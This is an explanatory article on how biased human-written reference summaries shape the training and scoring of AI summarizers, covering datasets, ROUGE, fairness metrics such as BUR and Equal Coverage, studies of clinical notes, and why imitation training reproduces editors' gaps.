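# Biased human-written summaries as ground truth for training and testing AI summarizers

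## How summarizers are trained and scored on human-written summaries

Automatic summarization uses a computer to shorten a text, such as a news story, a court judgment or the notes from a hospital stay, while keeping its most important content. Since the mid-2010s, developers have mostly built summarizers from examples. They collect texts with human-written summaries, train a model to produce similar summaries, and score it by how closely its summaries of other texts in the collection match the human-written ones.

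A reference summary is a summary that serves as the right answer. Researchers often call it a "gold" summary or the "ground truth", a general term for whatever a training or testing procedure treats as correct, whether or not it is. The people who write reference summaries, called editors here, include journalists, caseworkers, freelance writers and crowdworkers, who do small tasks online for pay.

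An editor who summarizes a text must choose what to leave out. These choices become a problem when editors regularly omit, soften or slant material about a particular group of people or point of view. A model trained on their summaries can learn the same bias, and if its output is scored against their summaries, it can then score higher for reproducing that bias.

### Where the reference summaries came from

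In *Neural Text Summarization* (2019), Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues define extractive summarization as copying the important fragments of a text into the summary, and abstractive summarization as paraphrasing them. Dahan and Stanovsky argue in *The State and Fate of Summarization Datasets* (2024) that the difference is now one of degree. A common measure of this difference is the share of words or phrases in a summary that do not occur in the source.

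The neural networks that write abstractive summaries are usually trained in two stages. In pretraining, developers have the network predict parts of a huge quantity of general text from other parts. For PEGASUS, a summarization model from 2019, they removed important sentences from documents and trained the model to regenerate them from the remaining text (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, *SummEval*, 2021). In fine-tuning, developers train the network further on a smaller set of examples of the one task they care about. For summarization, this dataset pairs each source text with a summary, usually only one.

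Even the smaller set has to be large, and paying people to write summaries is expensive, so dataset builders looked for existing texts to use instead. Dahan and Stanovsky surveyed 133 summarization datasets and found that 43 per cent rely on texts that weren't written as summaries of the source, such as headlines, abstracts of scientific papers and descriptions of videos. Only 35 of the datasets contain summaries written specially for them, and some of those summaries are machine-written. Datasets with purpose-written human summaries are, on average, less than a tenth the size of those gathered automatically.

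CNN/DailyMail, perhaps the most popular summarization dataset, began as a reading test. For *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (2015), Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues collected about 93,000 articles from the CNN website and 220,000 from the Daily Mail's. Both sites summarize parts of their articles in a few bullet points. Hermann and colleagues blanked out one name in a bullet and asked a model to fill the gap from the article. One bullet reported that a BBC producer would not press charges against the presenter Jeremy Clarkson, and the model had to find the producer's name.

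A year later, Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues rejoined the bullets in their original order and treated the result as a multi-sentence summary (*Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond*, 2016). This gave them 286,817 training pairs, with articles averaging 766 words and summaries averaging 53. They labelled the bullets "ground truth".

The bullets do not always read as a summary. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) includes one about a handbag in which the brand, Hermès, appears only at the end, with no clear link to the rest. Some references also contain stray text from the web page. Kryściński and colleagues found links to other stories, placeholder text and similar faults in about 4 per cent of the CNN/DailyMail test set. One reference on the footballer Michael Carrick ends with a pointer to a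 story about his team's Christmas party.

XSum, the other standard news dataset, contains 226,711 BBC articles published between 2010 and 2017, which Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018) collected for *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* Each article begins with an introductory sentence, usually written by the article's author. Narayan and colleagues removed that sentence from the article and used it as the reference summary. But journalists write that sentence to open the story, and may include a fact that appears nowhere else in the article. The reference then contains a fact that the source doesn't. Dahan and Stanovsky cite a manual check of XSum and a headline dataset in which about half the sampled summaries were incomplete or contained things missing from the article.

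Narayan and colleagues print an example that shows how much an editor decides in one line. The article reports that a middle-aged man and a young girl died when a light aircraft came down on a Portuguese beach. The reference summary calls them "a man and a child", so the editor kept the man's sex but dropped the girl's. One sentence proves nothing about the editor, but XSum's training set contains 204,045 such sentences, and many involve choices about whom to mention and in what words.

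People who write summaries specifically for a dataset have the same freedom to choose what to include. Kryściński and colleagues asked people to summarize 100 news articles and mark the sentences they had relied on. The articles averaged about 17 sentences, and three or more people agreed on an average of only 0.6 sentences per article. When the writers had to answer three set questions about the article, the figure rose to 1.4. A dataset with one reference per source keeps only one person's selection, so it can contain a systematic preference even if no single summary is wrong.

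### Imitation training and ROUGE

Imitation training works one word at a time. The model receives the source text and the opening words of the reference summary, and it assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the editor's next word more probable, without checking whether that word was a good choice. Over many passes through the dataset, this raises the probability of the reference summaries as far as the procedure can (in technical terms, it maximizes their likelihood given the source).

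To score a trained model, developers have it summarize sources that they kept out of training. People could judge the summaries, but Lin, who introduced the standard automatic score in *ROUGE* (2004), estimated that even simple human marking on the scale of one annual summarization competition would take more than 3,000 hours. ROUGE is a family of automatic scores that instead count the words or word sequences a summary shares with a reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts single words.

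Suppose the reference is "The patient has pain and lives alone" and the model writes "The patient lives alone". The two share four words.

- Recall is the share of the reference's words that the model's summary contains: 4 of 7, or 0.57.
- Precision is the share of the model's words that the reference contains: 4 of 4, or 1.
- F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here comes to 0.73.

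Lin's basic definition uses recall. Nallapati and colleagues preferred F1 because recall alone favours long summaries. A model that copied the whole source would miss very few of the reference's words. Two other common versions are ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest sequence of words that appear in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed.

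All of these scores compare wording, which is only a rough guide to meaning. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share three of its four words, so they get the same ROUGE-1 score. Their ROUGE-2 scores are also equal. ROUGE-L does distinguish them, giving the first 0.75 and the second 0.5. Competent summaries also tend to score low. When *References Matter* (2025) scored human summaries of the same news articles against one another, the average ROUGE-L was about 28 out of 100.

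### What human-written summaries still do in 2025 and 2026

General-purpose large language models have made much of this routine unnecessary because they can write a good summary on request without being fine-tuned on a summarization dataset. Zhang and colleagues attributed this ability to instruction tuning, which is further training on many tasks phrased as instructions. Their raters scored summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles for coherence, giving 4.02 out of 5 to an instruction-tuned model with about 350 million parameters and 2.65 to a model 500 times larger without that tuning.

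Developers can also train a summarizer on people's choices instead of human-written summaries. In preference training, people compare summaries that a model has produced and pick the better one. Fabbri and colleagues list an early case from 2019, in which people chose the best of four summaries from the language model GPT-2, and those choices were used to train it further. This method still depends on people's judgement of what makes a good summary.

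Specialist work still leans on the old method. Rodrigues and Lopes (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries*, set out to turn the notes from a hospital stay into the document that clinicians write when a patient leaves. They used clinicians' own discharge summaries in three ways:

- as fine-tuning targets for two small open models, with 20,357 hospital admissions;
- as the worked example in the prompt for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro;
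- as the "ground truth" for testing, with 982 admissions.

Every such test used the same randomly chosen summary as the worked example, so the model always saw one document's choices about what to include. Examples in prompts can have a large effect. When Zhang and colleagues added five XSum references, which readers rate poorly, to the prompt of a strong instruction-tuned model, the share of its summaries that raters found faithful to the article fell from 97 to 77 per cent. Generated text is also replacing clinicians' writing in some of this work. Rodrigues and Lopes describe a project that generated reference summaries for 700 discharge records and trained a model on them.

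Researchers still usually score summarizers against reference summaries. *References Matter* surveyed summarization papers from three research conferences in 2023 and 2024 and found that 79 per cent of them used ROUGE. When researchers used a language model as the judge, they gave it no reference about two thirds of the time.

Human summaries also remain the standard for models to beat. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared the reference summaries from five datasets with summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models. Raters preferred the human summary in 66 to 90 per cent of the pairings. In earlier studies, human writers did less well. Zhang and colleagues found freelance writers and the best model about level, and *References Matter* reported that models often scored slightly higher than people. The studies used different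 texts and raters, which may explain most of the difference. They rated qualities such as informativeness and coherence, so a set of summaries could score well on all of them and still treat men and women differently.

Liu and colleagues add that CNN/DailyMail and XSum are probably in the pretraining data of many language models. If so, those models were trained on the editors' summaries even if nobody fine-tuned them on either dataset.

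### Three meanings of "bias"

In statistics, bias is error that is consistently in one direction, as when a bathroom scale always reads two kilos heavy. The term doesn't imply unfairness. Kryściński and colleagues use it in a similarly neutral way when they describe "layout bias" in news. Journalists put the main facts first, and readers in their study found nearly 60 per cent of the important material in the first third of the article. A summarizer that favours opening paragraphs will therefore do well on news and badly on legal documents.

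Social bias is a systematic difference in how people from different groups fare, with no relevant justification. In summaries, it can be inclusion bias, when the group concerned affects which facts or opinions are included, or wording bias, when the group affects how an editor describes the same fact. Framing bias is a slant towards one political or moral reading, and either selection or wording can produce it.

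An editor has an unconscious bias if they treat groups differently without intending to or noticing. A collection of summaries can show a pattern of different treatment, but showing that the bias is unconscious requires evidence about the editors themselves. The same pattern could come from a deliberate decision, a style guide, or a word limit that makes editors cut whatever they consider least important. Whether the bias is unconscious hardly matters for training, because the model is trained only on the summaries the editors wrote.

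### An invented example: 100 pairs of case notes

In a made-up example, a care agency holds 100 pairs of case notes. The two notes in each pair are identical except that one is about a man and the other about a woman. Two texts that differ in a single attribute are called a counterfactual pair. All 200 notes record pain that matters to the person's care. Editors write one reference summary for each note, and they mention pain in 60 of the 100 summaries about men and 40 of the 100 about women.

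Both figures are too low, since pain belongs in every summary. The editors leave it out half the time overall, which is a fault whether the note is about a man or a woman. The gap of 20 percentage points between men and women is inclusion bias. The notes in each pair match, so differences in recorded condition can't explain the gap. Chance is also a poor explanation. If editors were equally likely to mention pain for either sex, and wrote each summary independently, a gap at least this wide would appear about once in 200 such exercises.

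The counts do not show why the editors did it, and someone reading the summaries one at a time would not see the pattern. Anyone who asked about one of the 60 women's summaries that omit pain would be told that space was short and that 40 of the men's summaries omit it too.

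## How bias in human-written summaries is measured, and what has been found

In the invented care agency, the bias became visible only when someone counted. What to count is less obvious, because an editor can favour a group in several ways and none of the measures below detects all of them.

### Where an editor's judgement enters

The biggest decision in writing a summary is which facts to keep. In *A Study of Human Summaries of Scientific Articles* (2020), Boni, Feigenblat and colleagues examined 561 summaries of computer science papers on ShortScience.org, an open website that gives writers very few instructions. They matched each summary sentence to the most similar sentence in the paper. About 28 per cent of the summary sentences matched the paper's introduction and another 28 per cent matched its experiments, while 8 or 9 per cent matched its results and 0.1 per cent matched its plans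 for future work.

When a source contains disagreement, the editor also decides whose views to report and how fully. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, give the example of four reviews of a chair, two by happy buyers and two by unhappy ones. The unhappy buyers complained about the smell, the colour (closer to neon orange than red), the footrest, the general quality and the cost of returning the chair. A summary by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 included the complaint about the smell and a remark that some reviewers question the quality. It left out the other complaints but explained whom the chair suits and why. An editor with a word limit could easily make the same cuts.

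In Boni and colleagues' collection, about 125 of the 561 summaries included the editor's own opinion of the paper. Most of these opinions were neutral, and positive ones were about twice as common as negative ones.

Order and wording can change a reader's impression even when the facts stay the same. A summary that opens with praise and closes with complaints reads differently from one that does the reverse. *Physician Use of Stigmatizing Language in Patient Medical Records* (2021) collects examples of loaded wording from 600 notes by 138 clinicians. One note reads "He insists the pain is behind his knee." Writing "He has pain behind his knee" would record the same complaint without hinting at disbelief.

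An editor's background may affect all of these choices. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) argues that people from different backgrounds find different topics relevant, so their summaries favour different topics. It predicts that a pool of mostly people in their twenties, like the one it attributes to a 2020 project by Stiennon and colleagues, will underrepresent what interests older people. This prediction is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it.

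### Comparing a summary with its source

Inclusion bias is usually measured by comparing a group's share of the summary with its share of the source. This requires a standard for what share is fair. Under proportional representation, a group that makes up a quarter of the source should make up about a quarter of the summary. Under equal representation, every group should get the same share of the summary, whatever its share of the source. Zhang and colleagues define both standards but use the proportional one in their tests, reasoning that a summary should compress the source without changing its balance.

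Zhang and colleagues' main measure is the Binary Unfair Rate (BUR), the percentage of summaries that count as unfair. A summary is unfair by this measure if any group's share of it is less than 0.8 times that group's share of the source. They cite a guide to employment testing for this tolerance of 0.8. They write that political opinions call for a tolerance at least this strict and that product reviews do not, but they used 0.8 for both.

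BUR treats a near miss and a total omission alike, so they add the Unfair Error Rate (UER), which measures the size of the shortfall:

UER = (1/r) × Σ max(0, share of source − share of summary)

Here r is the number of groups, and the sum runs over all of them. A group that gets more than its share adds nothing.

Suppose a product has eight reviews of equal length, six positive and two negative. The positive reviews make up 75 per cent of the source and the negative ones 25 per cent. With a tolerance of 0.8, a fair summary must give at least 60 per cent of its room to the positive reviews and at least 20 per cent to the negative ones. Three possible summaries would fare as follows:

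| Positive / negative share of the summary | Proportional standard | UER (percentage points) | Equal standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% / 22% | Fair | 1.5 | Unfair |
| 84% / 16% | Unfair to negative reviews | 4.5 | Unfair |
| 50% / 50% | Unfair to positive reviews | 12.5 | Fair |

Two of the three summaries fail the proportional test, so BUR is 67 per cent. The even split has the largest error, although a shopper who wants to know what can go wrong with the product might prefer it.

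BUR also gets harder to satisfy as the number of groups rises. If the same eight reviews are grouped by star rating and only one gave three stars, that review makes up 12.5 per cent of the source and needs 10 per cent of the summary, which is five words in a 50-word summary. If the editor leaves it out, the summary is unfair under BUR, however well the rest is balanced.

A collection of summaries can have a high BUR without a consistent slant. If half the summaries underrepresent the positive reviews and the other half underrepresent the negative ones, BUR is 100 per cent, but the collection as a whole favours neither side. Inclusion bias is a systematic difference, so BUR alone cannot establish it.

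Computing a group's share of the source is easy when every review has a label. Its share of the summary is harder to compute, because editors paraphrase and merge what several people wrote. Zhang and colleagues estimate it in three ways:

- Word matching looks up each word of the summary in the reviews. A word that occurs only in positive reviews counts as positive, and a word that occurs in both kinds counts for both.
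- BERTScore uses a language model to compare the meaning of the summary with the meaning of each group's reviews.
- BARTScore uses another language model to estimate how well each group's reviews, taken together, support the summary as a whole.

Word matching is the easiest method to follow and the crudest. If the reviewers wrote "smell" and the editor writes "stench", the word doesn't count as a match for any reviewer. The method also doesn't account for order, and a verb that signals doubt, such as "insists", barely changes the result.

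### Coverage instead of proportion

Proportional measures work poorly when sources repeat the same points, as reviews do. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a product for which 67 per cent of the reviews are positive and mostly make the same two points, while the other 33 per cent are negative and make four different points. To give the positive reviews two thirds of the space, a summary has to repeat one of their points. A summary that makes each point once is more useful but gets a lower fairness score.

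An alternative measure, Equal Coverage, compares how well each group's reviews support the content of a summary. GPT-3.5 first splits the summary into simple statements. An entailment model, which is trained to judge whether one text implies another, then estimates the probability that each review supports each statement. A group's coverage is the average of these probabilities over all its reviews and the statements. The Equal Coverage score is the average gap between each group's coverage and the coverage of all reviews together, so a score of zero is perfectly fair.

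A summary of the same eight reviews might make four statements about the product. All six positive reviews support the statement that it is comfortable, and three of them support the statement that it is cheap. Both negative reviews support the statement that it smells, and one supports the statement that it wobbles. Pairing each positive review with each statement gives 6 × 4 = 24 pairs, and the review supports the statement in 9 of them, so coverage is 0.375. The negative reviews give 2 × 4 = 8 pairs, with support in 3, so their coverage is also 0.375. The Equal Coverage score is therefore zero. But if the four statements are equally long, the positive reviews get only half the summary despite being three quarters of the reviews, so the summary is unfair under BUR.

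Li and colleagues also propose Coverage Parity, which applies to a whole collection. It subtracts the average coverage for a set of reviews from each review's coverage, keeps the plus or minus sign, and averages the results for each group across the collection. Accidental errors in opposite directions cancel out, so a consistent slant remains. This is much closer to what inclusion bias means, and it also shows which group benefits. On Amazon reviews, most of the 13 language models tested gave too much coverage to negative reviews, while an older summarizer called COOP favoured positive ones. Li and colleagues did not score human-written references this way.

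A comparison of Equal Coverage with people's judgements used 25 summaries on which it disagreed with the proportional measure. Three raters read each set of reviews and judged whether the summary was fair or leaned positive or negative. Their judgements were closer to Equal Coverage for 17 summaries and closer to the proportional measure for 8.

The instructions may have helped, because raters first had to identify every distinct opinion in the reviews, which invites them to think about coverage. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) goes further and gives its raters a rule, under which a summary that mentions 80 per cent of the distinct negative opinions and 50 per cent of the distinct positive ones leans negative. The rule counts each opinion once, however many reviewers hold it, which makes it a third standard.

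The reliability of Equal Coverage also depends on how accurate its entailment model is. Li and colleagues knew of no test data for checking such models on reviews or tweets, although they got broadly similar scores with different entailment models.

### How fair the review references are

Zhang and colleagues applied BUR to human-written reference summaries of Amazon and Yelp reviews, each covering eight reviews, and to GPT-3.5's summaries. They describe the sample as 100 references. The table gives the percentage of summaries that failed:

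| Matching method | Amazon, human | Amazon, GPT-3.5 | Yelp, human | Yelp, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 95.0 | 68.3 | 68.0 | 21.0 |
| BERTScore | 95.0 | 76.7 | 53.0 | 36.0 |
| BARTScore | 91.7 | 93.3 | 56.0 | 64.0 |

They conclude that the references are unfair, and more unfair than GPT-3.5's summaries. The first claim holds under all three methods, given their strict tolerance. The Amazon figures are higher partly because the Amazon reviews fall into five groups, one per star rating, while the Yelp reviews fall into three.

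The comparison with GPT-3.5 is much weaker. The gap is large with word matching, smaller with BERTScore, and slightly reversed with BARTScore. The Amazon percentages fit a sample of 60 summaries, not 100. If the sample was 60, the BARTScore difference on Amazon is a single summary.

Some of the figures for the human summaries also look wrong. On Amazon, word matching and BERTScore give the same UER, 18.5 points, as well as the same BUR, although they work in quite different ways. That UER also seems too high. The groups' shares of the source add up to 100 per cent, so with five groups UER cannot exceed 20 points. A score of 18.5 would mean that the references gave almost no room to the ratings that the reviewers had actually given, which is hard to believe. The word-matching figure for Yelp, 26.4 out of a possible 33.3, is doubtful for the same reason. GPT-3.5's word-matching scores are 4.0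 and 3.1.

BARTScore's estimates are the best supported. Zhang and colleagues found that they had a correlation of about 0.91 with human counts on a set of tweets about the allergy drug Claritin. By that method, the average shortfall (UER) on Amazon is 9.4 points for human summaries and 9.5 for GPT-3.5 summaries. On Yelp, fewer of the human summaries failed, but their average shortfall was larger, at 10.1 points compared with 6.3 for GPT-3.5.

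Even so, the automatic scores are unreliable for ranking summarizers. Zhang and colleagues used a software tool to break some of the models' Yelp summaries into small units of content, then had annotators check the units and count how much came from each group. By this count, 15 per cent of the summaries by text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model, were unfair, compared with 42 per cent of GPT-3.5's. The average of the three automatic methods reversed the order, with 43 per cent for text-davinci-003 and 39 per cent for GPT-3.5. They did not do this count for the human references.

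The table also doesn't show which reviews the editors neglected. They may have consistently favored praise, consistently favored complaints, or found eight reviews too many to balance in a few sentences. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old. Liu and colleagues found in 2026 that human references were still more informative and more faithful to the source than current models' summaries, but they did not measure how much space each group got.

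### Summaries by writers from different groups

Another approach is to compare the people who write the references. Jørgensen and Søgaard (2021), in *Evaluation of Summarization Systems across Gender, Age, and Race*, took the opening paragraphs of 975 Wikipedia biographies, 700 of men and 275 of women. They recruited people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to enter the three most important sentences of each text. This produced 1,185 summaries, 53 per cent of them by women and 76 per cent by white people.

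Jørgensen and Søgaard then used these summaries as references to score MatchSum, a system from 2020 that also works by picking sentences:

| Writers of the references | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.436 | 0.347 |
| White women | 0.418 | 0.338 |
| Other women | 0.371 | 0.291 |
| Other men | 0.347 | 0.254 |

The writer's sex made little difference to the scores overall. MatchSum's ROUGE-1 score was 0.417 against men's summaries and 0.407 against women's, and its ROUGE-L score was the same for both. The difference in scores between white and other writers was much larger. Jørgensen and Søgaard conclude that summarization systems are biased towards some groups and "fundamentally unfair".

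The scores support only the narrower claim that MatchSum's selections resembled those of white writers more closely. ROUGE measures overlap, so it can't be used to tell which selection is better. White men might have made better selections than the others, or they and MatchSum might have overlooked the same things.

The difference may also have causes unrelated to anyone's view of what matters. The 1,185 summaries covered 975 biographies, so the groups mostly summarized different texts, and some texts are easier for MatchSum than others. Effort could also vary between groups. Jørgensen and Søgaard discarded answers from people who worked unusually fast, but someone could still paste in three sentences without working fast enough to be excluded. Black writers produced only about 130 of the summaries, and Asian and Hispanic writers about 50 each, so Jørgensen and Søgaard combined everyone who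 wasn't white into one category. They call the underrepresentation of some groups a major limitation.

These scores also concern who wrote the summary, whereas inclusion bias concerns the people it describes. The makeup of a pool of editors does not show whether their summaries have this bias, since even a mixed pool could share a habit of cutting women's achievements. Testing for that would require splitting the references by the sex of the person in the biography, which Jørgensen and Søgaard's table of scores does not do.

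In a second study, Jørgensen and Søgaard considered the sex of each biography's subject. Raters chose between a summary by MatchSum and one by TextRank, a much simpler system from 2004. Most groups preferred MatchSum, but women under 30 preferred TextRank by 48.1 to 45.4 per cent, and Black raters under 30 preferred it by 49.0 to 43.1 per cent. Jørgensen and Søgaard report both results as statistically significant, though the margins are narrow. When the biography was of a woman, white and non-white raters preferred different systems.

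The younger raters may have chosen TextRank because it kept the first sentence of the biography about twice as often as MatchSum. That sentence usually explains who the person is, and a reader who doesn't know the name needs it more.

### Clinicians' notes and letters of recommendation

Crowdworkers paid by the task may write differently from professionals. Clinicians are the most relevant professionals here because Rodrigues and Lopes, among others, use clinicians' documents as ground truth. A clinical note is a kind of summary, because the clinician condenses a conversation and an examination into about a page.

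*Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine* (2022) analysed the words in 1.8 million critical care notes from a US hospital. Physicians wrote less about Black and Asian patients' pain than about white patients' pain, and more about women's emotions than men's. Notes about Black women contained the most words associated with working through a problem, such as "since" and "otherwise".

Other studies have looked for wording that casts doubt on the patient. *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt* (2024) found such wording in 71.0 per cent of 54,936 hospital admission notes, and significantly more often in notes about Black patients than in notes about white patients. *Home Health Care Clinicians' Use of Judgment Language* (2023) found judgemental wording in about one in ten home care notes, with odds up to 9 per cent higher for Black and Hispanic patients. *Racial bias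 in clinician assessment of patient credibility* (2025) searched 13.1 million notes for terms that undermine a patient's credibility and found them in 0.82 per cent. Much of the variation in these rates must come from differences in what each team counted.

The results are mixed. *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes* (2025) found that Black patients' notes were more likely to contain both stigmatizing language and language that respects the patient's preferences and autonomy. *Exploring the Patient's Lifeworld* (2026) found that clinicians included personal details that present the patient as an individual for 69 per cent of Black patients and 63 per cent of white patients. The differences between racial groups were well within what chance would produce.

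All of these studies compare notes with other notes. If notes about one group mention pain less often, the clinicians may have left it out, or those patients may have had less pain, been sedated or been admitted for something else. Researchers can adjust only for recorded differences, such as diagnosis.

Comparing clinicians' notes with recordings of visits can reveal inclusion bias. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (2024) compared notes with transcripts of 49 visits at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. For issues the patient had raised, 31 of the notes accurately reflected the transcript, and for issues the clinician had raised, 21 did. Most notes left something out. The method suits a test for inclusion bias, but only 4 of the patients were women and 8 were African American, far too few to compare groups.

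Letters of recommendation also condense a person's record, and the evidence of bias in them is mixed too. *Why so Few, Still?*, a review of the obstacles facing women of colour in universities, cites two studies in which letters for women contained more phrases that raise doubt, such as "She is unlikely to become a superstar, but she is very solid." A more recent study, *Linguistic Analysis of Racial and Gender Biases in Letters of Recommendation* (2026), compared 192 letters for men and 239 for women applying to train as neurologists. Its main analysis found no significant differences by sex, but among letters by full professors, those for men contained more gendered language.

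### Experiments that give people altered texts

With counterfactual pairs, like the matched notes in the care agency example, differences between the summaries can't come from real differences between the people described. Researchers have tested summarization models with such pairs. Several studies come close to doing the same with people, but no one seems to have published an experiment that had people summarize the pairs and then analysed what they kept.

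*Why so Few, Still?* describes an experiment in which 238 psychologists reviewed a curriculum vitae that was identical except for having a man's or a woman's name on it. They made four times as many doubt-raising comments about the woman's. This shows bias in how people write about identical records, but the psychologists were judging a job candidate rather than summarizing a record.

The closest evidence for written prose comes from the control group in *Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026). Forty students in Bangladesh, working without AI, each read a short biography and wrote a career plan for the person in it. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in name and pronouns. A classifier labelled each sentence of the plans as "agentic" (about goals, independence and achievement) or "communal" (about warmth and cooperation). The share of agentic sentences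 was 11.7 percentage points higher in plans for men. With 20 plans in each group, the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). Writing a career plan also involves speculating about the person's future, which a summary shouldn't do.

Retelling experiments are closer to summarizing, since people have to reproduce a story and inevitably shorten it. For *Once Upon a Time There Was a Math Contest*, Ganske and Hebl (2001) wrote a story about a student who loses a mathematics competition, cries, bakes cookies, beats pillows, goes shopping and goes running. The student was called John for nine groups of three people and Sylvia for eight groups. In each group, one person retold the story aloud to the next, who retold it to the third, who told it to everyone.

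People who retold John's story forgot that he had cried (89 per cent), talked to his best friend (89 per cent) and baked cookies (67 per cent). Those who retold Sylvia's forgot that she had gone running (92 per cent), beaten pillows (83 per cent) and hated her rival (67 per cent). Some people made up details, such as Sylvia hugging a teddy bear or John drinking a beer.

Ganske and Hebl designed the exercise as a classroom demonstration and report no significance test for these percentages. The percentages are consistent with 27 individual retellings of John's story and 24 of Sylvia's, but the retellings within a group are not independent, because the second teller never heard the details the first one left out. They also list different forgotten details for each version and do not report how often Sylvia's tellers forgot that she had cried, so the size of the difference between the two versions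 is unknown.

Later work with chains of people supports the general effect. Dallimore, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Many Mickles Make a Muckle*, showed students the faces of eight women and eight men, each with six personality traits. Overall, the women and the men had the same traits. Each student studied the faces with the traits that the previous student had remembered for them, and after four students the women's traits had become more stereotypically feminine and the men's more masculine. The effect was modest in the first experiment and stronger when the faces appeared in a stereotyped workplace. Jacobs and Quinn (2022), in *Cultural reproduction of mental illness stigma and stereotypes*, found a similar shift in retellings of a story about a person with schizophrenia.

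An editor, however, works alone and has the text to hand. Kashima (2000), in *Maintaining cultural stereotypes in the serial reproduction of narratives*, notes that individuals often remember details that contradict a stereotype better than details that fit it, even though chains of people tend to preserve the ones that fit. An editor might therefore keep the detail about John's cookies because it is surprising.

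The most suitable data come from a study with another purpose. In *Close or Distant Past?*, Li, Leidner and colleagues (2020) gave Serb and Bosniak participants a news article about a military operation that killed more than 3,000 civilians. In one version Serbs were the perpetrators and Bosniaks the victims, and in the other the roles were reversed. The two versions were otherwise largely identical except for the location. All 477 people in the analysis had to summarize the article in their own words, but the researchers used the summaries only to check that people had understood it.

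## How training passes the editors' bias to the model

In the invented care agency, editors mention pain in 60 per cent of their summaries about men and 40 per cent of those about women, although the notes are identical. A model trained to imitate these editors will tend to reproduce the gap, and the formula behind imitation training explains why. It is harder to establish how far this happens in practice, because bias in a summary can also come from sources other than the editors.

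### Why the best imitator copies the gap

Imitation training lowers the loss, which for one reference summary is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that summary. The loss is near zero when the probability is near 1, and it grows as the probability shrinks. Models assign probabilities one word at a time, but the logarithms of the word probabilities add up to the logarithm for the whole summary, so each summary can be treated as a single unit.

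Two editors will rarely write the same summary of a note. Let p(y) be the probability that an editor writes the summary y, and q(y) the probability that the model assigns to it. The average loss for that note, or expected cross-entropy, is

−Σ p(y) log q(y)

where the sum runs over all possible summaries. It splits into two parts:

−Σ p(y) log q(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log [p(y) ÷ q(y)]

The first term is the entropy of the editors' distribution. It measures how much editors differ from one another and does not depend on the model. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the editors'.

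The divergence is never negative. The natural logarithm of any positive number z is at most z − 1, so Σ p log (q ÷ p), which is minus the divergence, is at most Σ p (q ÷ p − 1), which is at most 1 − 1 = 0. The divergence is zero only if the model's probabilities match the editors' for every summary. The loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the editors' distribution, whatever that distribution is, because the formula doesn't take account of what a summary should contain.

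The table applies this to the agency's summaries about women, looking only at whether each one mentions pain:

| Model's probability of mentioning pain | Entropy | Divergence | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.673 | 0 | 0.673 |
| 50% | 0.673 | 0.020 | 0.693 |
| 60% | 0.673 | 0.081 | 0.754 |
| 90% | 0.673 | 0.751 | 1.424 |
| 99% | 0.673 | 2.094 | 2.767 |

Every summary should mention pain, but the loss rises steeply as the model's rate of mentioning it approaches 100 per cent. At exactly 100 per cent the loss is infinite, because the model gives zero probability to the summaries in which editors left pain out. A model that mentioned pain for women as often as the editors do for men would also have a higher loss than one that copied the editors' gap between women and men.

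More summaries from the same editors reduce random error but do not correct the editors' bias. In a sample of 100 summaries about women, the share that mention pain will usually fall within about 10 percentage points of the editors' underlying rate of 40 per cent, and in a sample of 10,000 it will usually fall within 1 point. The model can therefore learn the 40 per cent rate more precisely from the larger sample, but the rate it learns will be no closer to 100 per cent.

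*Stable but Wrong* (2026) demonstrates this with multi-step mathematics problems. The experimenters fine-tuned a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on some problems with wrong answers that followed a fixed rule and others with correct answers. As training continued, the loss fell and levelled off, while the model's true accuracy on the problems with wrong answers declined. Anyone who watched only the loss would have thought training was going well.

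The argument holds only if the model can tell which notes are about women. If the agency removed every sign of sex from its notes, the two notes in each pair would be identical, and the best imitator would mention pain half the time for both. In real notes, removing names and pronouns is rarely enough, since words such as "mother" also indicate sex.

### From probabilities to actual summaries

A reader sees one summary, so the developer needs a rule for turning the model's probabilities into text. This step, called decoding, can change the size of the gap.

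A model can sample, which means drawing each word at random according to its probability. If it has learned the editors' probabilities exactly, it will mention pain for 60 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women, as the editors did. A model can also always take the more likely option. It then mentions pain for every man and no woman, because pain is more likely to be mentioned than left out for men, but not for women. This widens the gap from 20 points to 100 without changing the model's probabilities, and it would do the same if the editors' rates were 51 and 49 per cent.

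Many systems work between these extremes, using a setting called temperature. A low temperature makes likely options even more likely. A temperature of 0.5 squares the two probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, so the rates become 69 per cent for men and 31 per cent for women, a gap of 38 points.

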